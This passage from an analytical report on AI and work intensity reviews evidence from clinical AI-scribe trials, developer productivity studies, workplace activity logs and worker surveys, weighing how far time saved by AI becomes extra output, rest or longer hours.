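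A smaller trial at UW Health, a hospital group based in Wisconsin, found a larger improvement. It used a "stepped-wedge" design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but start dates are assigned at random. The 66 clinicians started in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. A combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The improvement lasted for the rest of the trial, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), so early enthusiasm alone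 doesn't explain it.

The clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Their work outside working hours seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but much of that result came from a few extreme values. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. In interviews afterwards, ten participants described less stress, a lower mental load and more attention to the patient. This is the clearest trial evidence that an AI tool can make an hour of work less intense, although the participants had all been willing to try a scribe. However, in a review of 13 studies of such tools, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, estimates of how much burnout would change in a new setting range from an improvement to no improvement.

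About 800 UW Health clinicians now have the AI scribe, according to the health system's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. The number with a human scribe, who listens in remotely and writes the notes, has dropped from 250 to 35, cutting costs by $4.4 million. Clinicians who lose a human scribe may end up with more work. At one emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The trial averages mostly describe clinicians who used to type or dictate their own notes.

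### Minutes saved and patients added

A clinician who finishes notes sooner can go home earlier or see another patient. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this choice. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic medical centres, of whom 1,809 got an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025, most of them by choice. In a difference-in-differences comparison, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.

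Clinicians' total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they seem to have spent part of the saving on other computer work. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest they were checking notes or answering patients' messages. Time in the system outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction therefore came during scheduled hours, when clinicians had to be at work anyway.

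Clinicians who adopted a scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, mostly because their visits fell less than other clinicians' did. Before statistical adjustments, visits fell by 1.47 a week among those who adopted a scribe and by 1.83 among the others.

The extra visits may still have used up most of the time saved. Clinicians with a scribe had about 28 visits a week beforehand, so 0.49 more visits is an increase of 1.7%. If visits fill the scheduled time, the increase would take 1.7% of eight hours, or about 8 minutes. Each visit also creates record work, which took these clinicians more than seven hours for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Some of that work happens during the visit, but if all of it came afterwards, the extra visits would take nearly 8 minutes more, or about 16 in total. The table repeats this rough calculation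 for several groups, without and with separate time for record work.

| Clinicians with a scribe | Record time saved per 8 scheduled hours | Extra visits a week | Time those visits need per 8 scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 minutes | 0.49 | 8–16 minutes |
| Used it in at least half of visits | 21 minutes | 1.02 | 16–32 minutes |
| Primary care | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 2–5 minutes |
| Medical specialists | 10 minutes | 0.67 | 13–24 minutes |
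| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 39 minutes | 1.94 | 30–60 minutes |

These ranges understate the uncertainty because the visit estimates are imprecise, and the one for primary care could easily be zero. Even so, the groups differ too much to support a simple rule that saved time turns into extra patients. Primary care clinicians saved a lot of time but added almost no visits. Medical specialists added visits that needed more time than the little they had saved. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw about two more patients a week and also cut their record work outside scheduled hours by 20 minutes per eight scheduled hours.

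None of the five centres required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues think some of the extra visits may have filled free slots between patients. These slots are a good example of Green's porosity, and filling them leaves the day the same length but removes a chance to rest or catch up. The study did not measure burnout, so it can't show whether clinicians found these days harder than days with more typing and fewer patients.

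*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not at one of the five centres, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each week, the adopters had 0.80 more visits and billed 1.81 more relative value units, which American insurers use to price a doctor's work. The extra units were worth about $3,044 a year per physician. UCSF had not asked for any extra output. The amount billed per visit also rose slightly, which could mean more care, more complete notes or inflated claims. Only more care would necessarily take extra work during the visit.

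One of the most widely quoted results comes from a survey with no comparison group. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems before they got an AI scribe and again 30 days later. Among the 186 in the burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also rated how hurried or rushed their note-writing was, a rare direct question about pace, and the average fell from 7.0 to 4.4 on a ten-point scale. They reported spending about 54 fewer minutes a week writing notes after hours and being more willing to fit in an urgent patient.

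The study's design probably makes the scribe look better than it is. Of 451 people who signed up, only 272 completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to finish. The scribe's manufacturer sent out the surveys at five of the six health systems, and the answers were not anonymous. The study also had no comparison group, and some of the improvement might have happened without the scribe. In the UCLA trial, physicians without one cut their time per note by 7%. Still, the two randomised trials also found less exhaustion, so the study's design is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

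### Developers who felt faster

Software developers may find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, whereas clinicians can compare a finished note with one they would have typed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, has run two trials with experienced developers of open-source software. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

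A mistake like this can intensify work if people make promises based on it. Suppose a job takes an hour without AI. At the trial's average, it would take 71 minutes with AI, but the developer thinks it takes 48. If she agrees to a 48-minute deadline, she has to work almost 50% faster than normal or finish in her own time. The same error could also distort surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

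The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error include no effect, running from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones. METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and that the trial understates the effect because it missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

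Their reluctance may be about effort as well as speed. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone might prefer the car because it is less tiring as well as faster. Neither trial measured effort, so developers in the first one could have been slower with AI and still found the work easier.

In the second trial, developers also worked on overlapping tasks, like those Ye saw. They would start an AI agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished, which made it hard to report how long either task took. Suppose two tasks each take an hour from start to finish, but a developer overlaps them and finishes both in 70 minutes. Recording an hour for each would hide the 50 minutes saved, while recording 35 minutes for each would show the saving but not the strain of switching between them.

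METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. No group worked without AI, so the experiment measures the gain from using a better model rather than from using AI at all. Because everyone had eight hours, the gain led to a faster program rather than less working time.

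### What can change after a trial

The scribe trials lasted between two and six months, and the before-and-after survey covered only 30 days. Rotenstein and colleagues consider their estimates most reliable for the first five months. Employers usually change workloads more slowly, because they have to notice the time saved before a ratchet effect can begin, and many revise budgets, staffing and targets only once a year. A study that ends in month five can therefore record the relief but miss any extra work that follows.

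A trial can hold targets down because few people have the tool. In the Copilot study, the median participant had only one close colleague with a licence, or about one in eight. A manager could hardly shorten a whole team's deadlines when so few of its members had Copilot. Managers can do so once everyone has the tool, and they had already begun to at the company where the developers in Miller and colleagues' study worked.

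Comparisons within one organisation can also hide a rise in workload that affects everyone. Suppose a clinic hears that AI scribes save time and adds two appointments a week to every clinician's schedule. Clinicians without a scribe now do 60 more minutes of evening paperwork a week, and those with one do 20 more. A difference-in-differences study would find that scribes cut evening work by 40 minutes a week (20 minus 60), even though everyone is working longer.

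The extra billing at UCSF appeared to grow the longer physicians had a scribe, but Holmgren and colleagues had fewer physicians to follow in the later months, so those estimates are less precise. The growth could come from rising expectations or from practice with the tool, which might also increase the time savings. To separate the two, a trial would have to randomly assign scribes to whole clinics, so that managers could set different workloads for clinics with and without them, and then keep measuring workloads and exhaustion through at least one annual budget cycle.

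## Activity logs from software teams and offices

Most trials of AI tools end within six months, but employers' computer systems keep recording activity for years. These activity logs show when someone saved a change to a program, opened an email or switched applications. They can cover a whole company before and after managers raise targets. They can't measure effort, though, and most of the people in them chose how much to use AI.

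### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to software, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

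The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output grew just as much among the 246 developers who were active in both periods, so new staff don't explain the rise. But conditions were close to ideal, because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools and much of its code was new. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain from AI was small and could have been due to chance.

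Comparing AI users with everyone else would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. He and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed over the same months as the comparison group. The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times. In the preferred version,

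$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ submitted in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ covers everything constant about that developer, such as skill, and $\gamma_t$ covers everything that affected the whole company that month. $A_{it}$ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of adoption, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. Suppose a developer's output rises by 30% after she starts using AI, while output among the comparison group rises by 10%. The estimated effect is then 1.30 / 1.10, or about 18%.

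He and colleagues also accounted for how much code AI had already written for each developer. In this analysis, output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and then grew with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The growth with use is weaker evidence of AI's effect than the initial jump, because productive developers also use more AI-written code. Time alone made little difference, as average output was 1.32 times its earlier level after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. A stricter method gives smaller effects.

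A general speedup could account for some of the gap between 1.46 and 2.09. This part of the increase reached the whole company in early 2026, including developers with no recorded AI use. The term $\gamma_t$ absorbs it, just as a comparison within one clinic would miss extra appointments added to every doctor's schedule. Better AI models and automated code review may explain much of this shared rise, and about a third of the supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. People may also have worked harder as the deadline approached. Output changed little when the target was announced, but that is only evidence against an immediate response to pressure.

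### Timestamps and working hours

To check whether developers had simply worked longer, He and colleagues looked at the times of their pull requests, reviews and commits (saved changes to code).

| Average per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days a month with recorded activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days a month with recorded activity | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |
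| Share of events outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |

Monthly output is the number of active days multiplied by output per active day, so their logarithms add up:

$$\log(\text{output}) = \log(\text{active days}) + \log(\text{output per active day})$$

At April 2026 levels of AI use, the model estimate is that AI raises the logarithm of output by 0.57. Extra active days account for 0.13 of that, or about a fifth. They account for a larger share of the initial jump at adoption, about a third, or half in a version of the model that allows for company-wide changes each month.

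Even the fifth is an upper limit, because an "active" day is any day on which someone left a timestamp. A developer might spend Tuesday and Wednesday on one change and submit it on Wednesday, which counts as one active day. If AI lets her submit something on both days, she has two active days without working any longer.

The length of the recorded day has the same problem. The time between a developer's first and last event averaged 4.7 hours before the target, and it grew by about 40 minutes after adoption. Suppose someone works eight hours a day and leaves $n$ timestamps at random moments. The average time between the first and the last is

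$$8 \times \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

hours. With four timestamps it is 4.8 hours, and with five it is 5.3. A single extra event therefore makes the day look half an hour longer, close to the change that He and colleagues found.

The rise in off-hours activity is harder to explain away, because an increase in events does not by itself raise the off-hours share. Commits almost doubled, so if they followed the overall pattern, developers were making about three times as many outside their usual hours. This fits Ye's account of people sending prompts in the evening. But a 9 p.m. timestamp could come from two hours of work or two minutes. The study also defined off-hours as more than five hours from the middle of a developer's typical day in 2024, so someone who has since moved to a later schedule would appear to be working off-hours.

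Pull requests per active day rose much more than active days did, but the logs cannot show how much of this came from better tools and how much from a faster pace. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features also grew faster than routine maintenance. However, AI may write longer code than a person would, so more lines need not mean more useful work. Some jobs also became broader. Managers produced about 86% more pull requests when they adopted AI, apparently because people who had written little code took it up again.

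### From writing to reviewing

The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Pull requests were also longer, so a reviewer who checked every line would have had roughly three and a half times as much to read.

Most reviewers didn't try. The company handed much of the checking to AI, and people approved more changes without writing a comment.

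| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares suggest that the doubling of load overstates the extra work. If 3.1 times as many pull requests came in but the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with comments grew to about 1.7 times its old level. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each would have only about 10% more of them. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Whether this made the job more intense depends on how long a silent approval takes. A reviewer may read the code for half an hour and find nothing to say, or may approve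 it after ten seconds.

Human review also became a bottleneck. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. Among those with a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company caught up mainly by sending less work through careful human review. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but they had no data on software failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

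Developers who write code with AI also have to check its work before they ask anyone else to. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, collected comments from Microsoft engineers who had attended a day of training on the tools. One senior developer said a coding task often needed five to ten clarifying prompts and several more about errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. The developer used the waiting time to review colleagues' code or attend meetings, which filled the gaps in the working day that Green calls porosity. Activity logs would show the developer's high output and many reviews, but not the loss of those gaps.

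### Microsoft engineers at equal hours

If people use AI most in the weeks they work longest, the effect of the longer hours will look like an effect of AI. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to separate the two using records of 16,223 engineers at Microsoft over 43 weeks in 2025. They compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with their weeks without it, adjusting for time spent in code editors and web browsers.

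Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest AI use, with coding and browsing time held equal. The increase was 21% for light use and 39% for moderate use, so it levelled off as use rose. Longer hours are unlikely to explain a difference this large, because an extra hour of coding is associated with only about 2% more pull requests in the same model. An engineer would need to code about 16 extra hours in a week to match the increase associated with heavy use.

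Heilman and colleagues describe adjusting for coding time as holding "measured development effort" constant, but coding time is closer to what Green calls extensive effort. The records count time when someone is actively using a program, so the model can adjust for an engineer who skips a coffee break to write code, but not for one who concentrates harder or hurries through the same hour. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that bursts of motivation could raise both Copilot use and output. Spending on AI is no better a measure of effort, since *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) finds that it varies at least 39-fold among engineers with similar numbers of commits.

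Two further tests make it less likely that a general burst of energy explains the results. Engineers' use of Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, email and other office programs had almost no relation to how many pull requests they completed. An engineer's use of the coding assistant was also nearly unrelated to teammates' output, whereas we would expect the two to rise together if a team deadline had driven everyone at once. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code as they wrote more code, so they did not increase their coding by reviewing less.

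These results don't show whether total hours went up or down, because the model adjusts for differences in coding time, including any that Copilot caused. Before that adjustment, people coded more in weeks when they used Copilot heavily. They may have turned to the tool because they were busy, or it may have encouraged them to keep coding.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues made no such adjustment in their study of newer tools, Claude Code and a version of Copilot that works through typed commands. They estimate that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they did not use them at all. But they must have worked at least five days in the heavy-use weeks, while some of the zero-use weeks may have been holidays. Both research teams work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

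### Email doubled, but the average day got shorter

Software teams leave unusually detailed records. For other office workers, the largest source is ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. It also sells tools for measuring the effects of AI, so it benefits if employers believe they lack such measurements. Its data come from its customers, who may differ from employers that do not monitor their staff.

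ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) compares the activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. The company says every category of work grew by between 27% and 346%, and concludes that AI "does not reduce workloads". Yet in ActivTrak's wider sample of 163,638 employees, the average workday shrank by 2% between 2023 and 2025, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes.

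Time spent on email can double without making the workday much longer if people spent little time on it before. The Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues measured both the time people spent reading messages and the length of whole email sessions, and either could serve as the baseline.

| Email time per day | Before | After a 104% rise | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light user of email | 20 minutes | 41 minutes | 21 minutes |
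| Reading time in the Copilot trial | 35 minutes | 71 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Email sessions in the Copilot trial | 140 minutes | 285 minutes | 145 minutes |

The first two increases could fit into an ordinary day if people cut back elsewhere, which makes them much easier to believe than ActivTrak's claim that no category shrank. Employees in the wider sample averaged 6 hours 17 minutes of productive time a day in 2023. If these users started from a similar level and every part of it grew by at least 27%, they would have gained at least 1 hour 42 minutes a day. In a later ActivTrak analysis, AI users had only 17 minutes more productive time than non-users. In the report's table, "collaboration time" also grew by just 5%, which contradicts the 27% minimum unless ActivTrak counts collaboration separately.

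A change in the amount of logging would explain why all the recorded activities rose together. For example, half the days before adoption might be missing from the records because people had only just joined the company or their employer had only just installed the monitoring software. If ActivTrak added up total time, every activity would then appear to double even if nobody's working day had changed. Averaging over recorded days would avoid this problem, but activity could still appear to rise if an employer started monitoring a second computer or the software began recognising more programs.

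Job changes could produce a similar pattern. A new team leader typically gets more email, more messages and more time in management software, and may start using a chatbot to cope with them. People may also try AI when a large project begins. In a before-and-after comparison, the project's extra work would then look like an effect of the tool. Email time fell in Dillon and colleagues' randomised trial. The trial tested an assistant built into email, whereas ChatGPT was by far the most used AI tool in ActivTrak's data, but random assignment makes the trial much better evidence about cause than ActivTrak's data.

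AI tools took up 0.8% of working hours in ActivTrak's 2025 data, or about four minutes of an average day. Four minutes of prompting could create a lot of email, but it seems too little to double the time that ordinary users spend on email.

The wider sample contains a more believable sign of intensification. The workday got 9 minutes shorter while productive time grew by 19 minutes, so the rest of the day shrank by 28 minutes, from 2 hours 36 minutes to 2 hours 8 minutes. Some of that lost time was probably breaks. But the software identifies work by the programs people use, so it may count a work conversation in the corridor as a gap and an hour spent distracted with a spreadsheet open as productive. The trend also covers everyone in the sample, not just AI users. By ActivTrak's own measure, the share of employees with too much work fell from 12% to 7%.

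### The 90-minute gap

ActivTrak's second analysis, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, covers 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies from April to September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the average workday span was 7.6 hours for non-users and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for AI users. Heavy users also switched between applications 15% more often than non-users, and their periods of uninterrupted focus averaged 38 minutes, compared with 48 for light users.

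A workday span includes breaks. If someone stops work at 4:30 p.m. and sends one prompt at 6 p.m., their span grows by 90 minutes, but they have done perhaps a minute of extra work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, nevertheless reported the gap in spans as up to 90 more minutes of work.

The figures for after-hours work are also odd. Non-users did 31.9% of their work outside scheduled hours. If this is a share of the 7.6-hour span, it comes to 2.4 hours a day, which suggests that many of the schedules in the software do not match people's real ones. Heavy users had almost the same share, 32.3%, and did about 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users. Those numbers fit a span of about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range for AI users. With a span of 9.1 hours, the difference would have been about half an hour. If this reading is right,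 the people who used AI most did not have the longest days.

People who already work long days may be more likely to use AI. Suppose half of a company's staff work six hours a day at a computer and the other half work nine, and AI has no effect on anyone's hours. If a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second use AI, users average 8.25 hours and non-users 6.75, a gap of 90 minutes. A longer day also makes it easier to meet ActivTrak's definition of a heavy user, which requires more than 45 minutes of AI use a day over at least five sessions.

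The software studies support this explanation, although they measured output rather than the length of the working day. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying the new Copilot tool, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it, than those who had created none. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters already had much higher output than their colleagues before they started using the tools.

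ActivTrak's earlier figures allow a rough check on whether using AI lengthens the workday. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of employees using AI rose from 53% to 80%. If starting to use AI added 48 to 90 minutes to a person's day, the range of gaps in the second analysis, the average day should have grown by 13 to 24 minutes, but it shrank by 9. The data show no sign of an effect that large, although something else could have shortened the day by more than AI lengthened it, and people in 2026 may use AI more heavily.

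ActivTrak had reported nearly the opposite three months earlier. In *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026) analysed 120,620 employees and concluded that "deep integration drives shorter workdays". The most advanced AI users had workday spans of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for people who used AI for routine tasks. This finding has the same weakness as the later one, because other factors, such as the kind of job people do, may affect both how they use AI and how long their workdays are.

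The definitions also seem to have changed. ActivTrak counted 80% of employees as AI users in March 2026, but Farris (2026), in *ActivTrak CEO*, put the figure at 43% in August, and nearly half of those users are unlikely to have given up AI. In July, ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026) warned readers not to compare its measures with those in the company's other publications. The company followed the same 120,620 people for three quarters, so it could compare the active hours of those who took up AI in that period with the hours of colleagues in similar jobs who did not. That would be far more informative than comparing users with non-users again.

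## Surveys of workers

Researchers can ask workers whether a gap between two emails was a rest or a difficult phone call, which a log can't show. The strongest survey evidence against intensification comes from South Korea, where two economists at the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 workers between 19 May and 17 June 2025.

### Time and output in Korea

Most surveys on this subject ask how much time AI saves, which doesn't show whether people then did more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* asked about time and output separately. People gave their total weekly hours and the hours they actually worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the time each one took. They also rated their current volume of output on each task, with 100 as the level before they used AI. Someone who did more in the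 same hours would report no time saved and an output of perhaps 120, while someone who did the same work and then rested would report time saved and an output of 100.

In the sample, 37.4% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Their working time had fallen by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, although roughly half of them had saved little or no time. Time savings had almost no relation to changes in output (the correlation was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one). The economists infer that workers took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, because their output targets tend to stay the same when a new tool is introduced. If so, their work became less intense.

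The sample is better than most because the economists used quotas and weights to match the Korean workforce by occupation, age and sex. But a correlation near zero can't support the inference by itself. Suppose nine people have equal workloads, and AI makes three of them 25% more productive.

| Workers | Change in working time | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| One who does the same work and rests | −20% | 0 |
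| One who splits the gain | −10% | +12.5% |
| One who keeps working the same hours | 0 | +25% |
| Six for whom AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Across these nine people, the correlation between time saved and extra output is exactly zero, even though their output has risen by about 4% on average and their working time has fallen by about 3%. People who turn the whole gain into output report no time saved, which lowers the correlation. The average change in output would better show where the gain went, but the paper doesn't state it.

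The reported increase in leisure at work accounts for only part of the time saved with AI. Someone who actively works 36 hours of a 40-hour week and saves 3.8% of that time gains about 82 minutes. If all of that became breaks, leisure's share of time at work would rise by 3.4 percentage points. The economists estimate that it rose by 1.3 points among users, or about half an hour a week. Users may have spent the rest on other tasks or finished work earlier. Both figures depend on what people said AI had changed, since nobody measured their breaks before they had the tools.

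More strangely, 36.1% of users said their output had fallen. Some may still be learning, since 40.4% of this group said they weren't used to the tools. Others may have misread the question, for example by giving the share of their output that they still produced themselves.

The best support for the economists' reading comes from people's ratings, from −5 to +5, of how AI had changed their job satisfaction. Among people with the same change in output, those who saved 10% of their time rated the change in satisfaction about 0.4 points higher than those who saved none. A 10% rise in output was associated with a rating only 0.07 points higher. Saving time would probably not have improved satisfaction this much if managers had immediately filled that time with work, although enthusiasts may exaggerate both the saving and the satisfaction. The survey is good evidence that many Korean users had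 some slack, but weaker evidence that most of the saved time became leisure.

### How much time people think they save

American surveys find similar average time savings, but the savings vary widely among workers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers in March 2026 had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week. The bureau asked these recent users how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI. A quarter said less than one, 31% said one to two, 15% said three to four and another 15% said more than four. AI saved no time for 10%, and 3% needed extra time because of it. If those who said more than four hours saved six each, recent users saved an average of about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week.

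Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Most workers (55%) didn't use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week. That 9% accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority, so the people who saved the most probably have the most say over their own time.

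Surveys of narrower groups give much higher figures. The consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) found that 42% of regular AI users in frontline jobs said they saved at least a full workday each week.

| Survey | Who answered | Large time savings |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | People who had used AI at work in the past week | 15% saved more than four hours |
| Lazer and colleagues | People who used AI at work at least monthly | About 20% saved eight hours or more |
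| BCG | Regular users in frontline jobs | 42% saved at least a full workday |

The groups differ, but such a large spread also suggests that people are guessing. METR's first trial with experienced developers showed that such guesses can be badly wrong.

Answers to the Census Bureau's question can also record extra work as time saved. Suppose an analyst uses AI to make a chart in 20 minutes, and she wouldn't have made it without AI because it would have taken two hours. She can truthfully answer that she would have needed another 100 minutes to finish her work without AI, although AI has added 20 minutes to her week. Such cases may be common. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, in which 21% of people who used AI at work said it had led them to take on tasks they wouldn't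 otherwise have done. Another 27% said it had replaced some of their old tasks. AI can therefore broaden some people's jobs and narrow others', and a question about hours saved doesn't measure either change.

BCG also found that 66% of the frontline users had little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved, and that more than half didn't put it into strategic work. BCG describes this as time that "leaks out of the organization", but employees might be using it to rest, for example by taking a full lunch break.

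### Higher expectations

The time that generative AI saves is less likely to be filled with more work if employers haven't raised their expectations. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. Around 80% of those who had used generative AI said it had made them more productive, but only about 30% said it had increased how much was expected of them at work. Two thirds said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work.

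The 30% figure is an average of two very different groups.

| | South Africa | UK, EU and US |
|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI at work | 84% | 55–70% |
| Say it has raised what is expected of them | More than half | Fewer than 20% in each |
| Say it has changed the scope of their daily work | More than 70% | Around 40% |
| Say their organisation has adopted AI | Just over half | 19–36% |

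South Africans made up a quarter of the sample and about 31% of the generative AI users. If they had answered like everyone else, the headline figure would have been below 20%. The results therefore suggest higher demands in the South African sample and fairly little change elsewhere.

One possible reason is that South African employers knew more about the tools. The ratchet theory implies that a manager who doesn't know staff are using ChatGPT has no reason to raise their targets because of it. Technology departments fit this explanation. They had the highest rate of official adoption, at 66%, and nearly half of the users there reported higher expectations, far more than in other professions. But expectations had risen for fewer than 20% of users in Britain, America and the EU alike, even though about a third of British and American respondents said their organisations had adopted AI, compared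 with a fifth in the EU.

The South African sample was also unusual. More than half of it was under 30, compared with 12% of the British sample, and it included more supervisors and technology workers. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and did not weight the answers to match each country's public sector. They ran the survey in March 2025, before many office workers had AI agents. By late 2026, more employers may have noticed what the tools can do.

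A more recent poll found that higher expectations were much more common, but Hubstaff, the company that commissioned it, sells time-tracking software and has an interest in the result. The October 2026 poll covered 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 46% of AI users said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using AI, while 5% said it expected less of them. The results are unweighted.

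Hubstaff asked what happened after people started using AI, not because of it, so promotions could explain some of the answers. In a survey reported by Fortune (2024), which addressed cause more directly, 21% of workers said their employers had asked them to do more as a direct result of AI. In the same survey, 47% said they had no idea how to achieve the productivity gains their employers expected. Hubstaff's poll came two years later and covered a different group of people, so the difference between the results can't show how much expectations have grown.

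Hubstaff also asked people what they did with the time they saved. The most common answer, from 39%, was that they finished work earlier, while 26% took on additional tasks and 15% said little had changed. Yet the company's press release, *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026), opens by claiming that the saved time brings employees no relief. "Finished work earlier" could mean that people completed a task ahead of schedule and started another, or that they went home. The poll doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't show whether higher expectations led to a harder or longer day.

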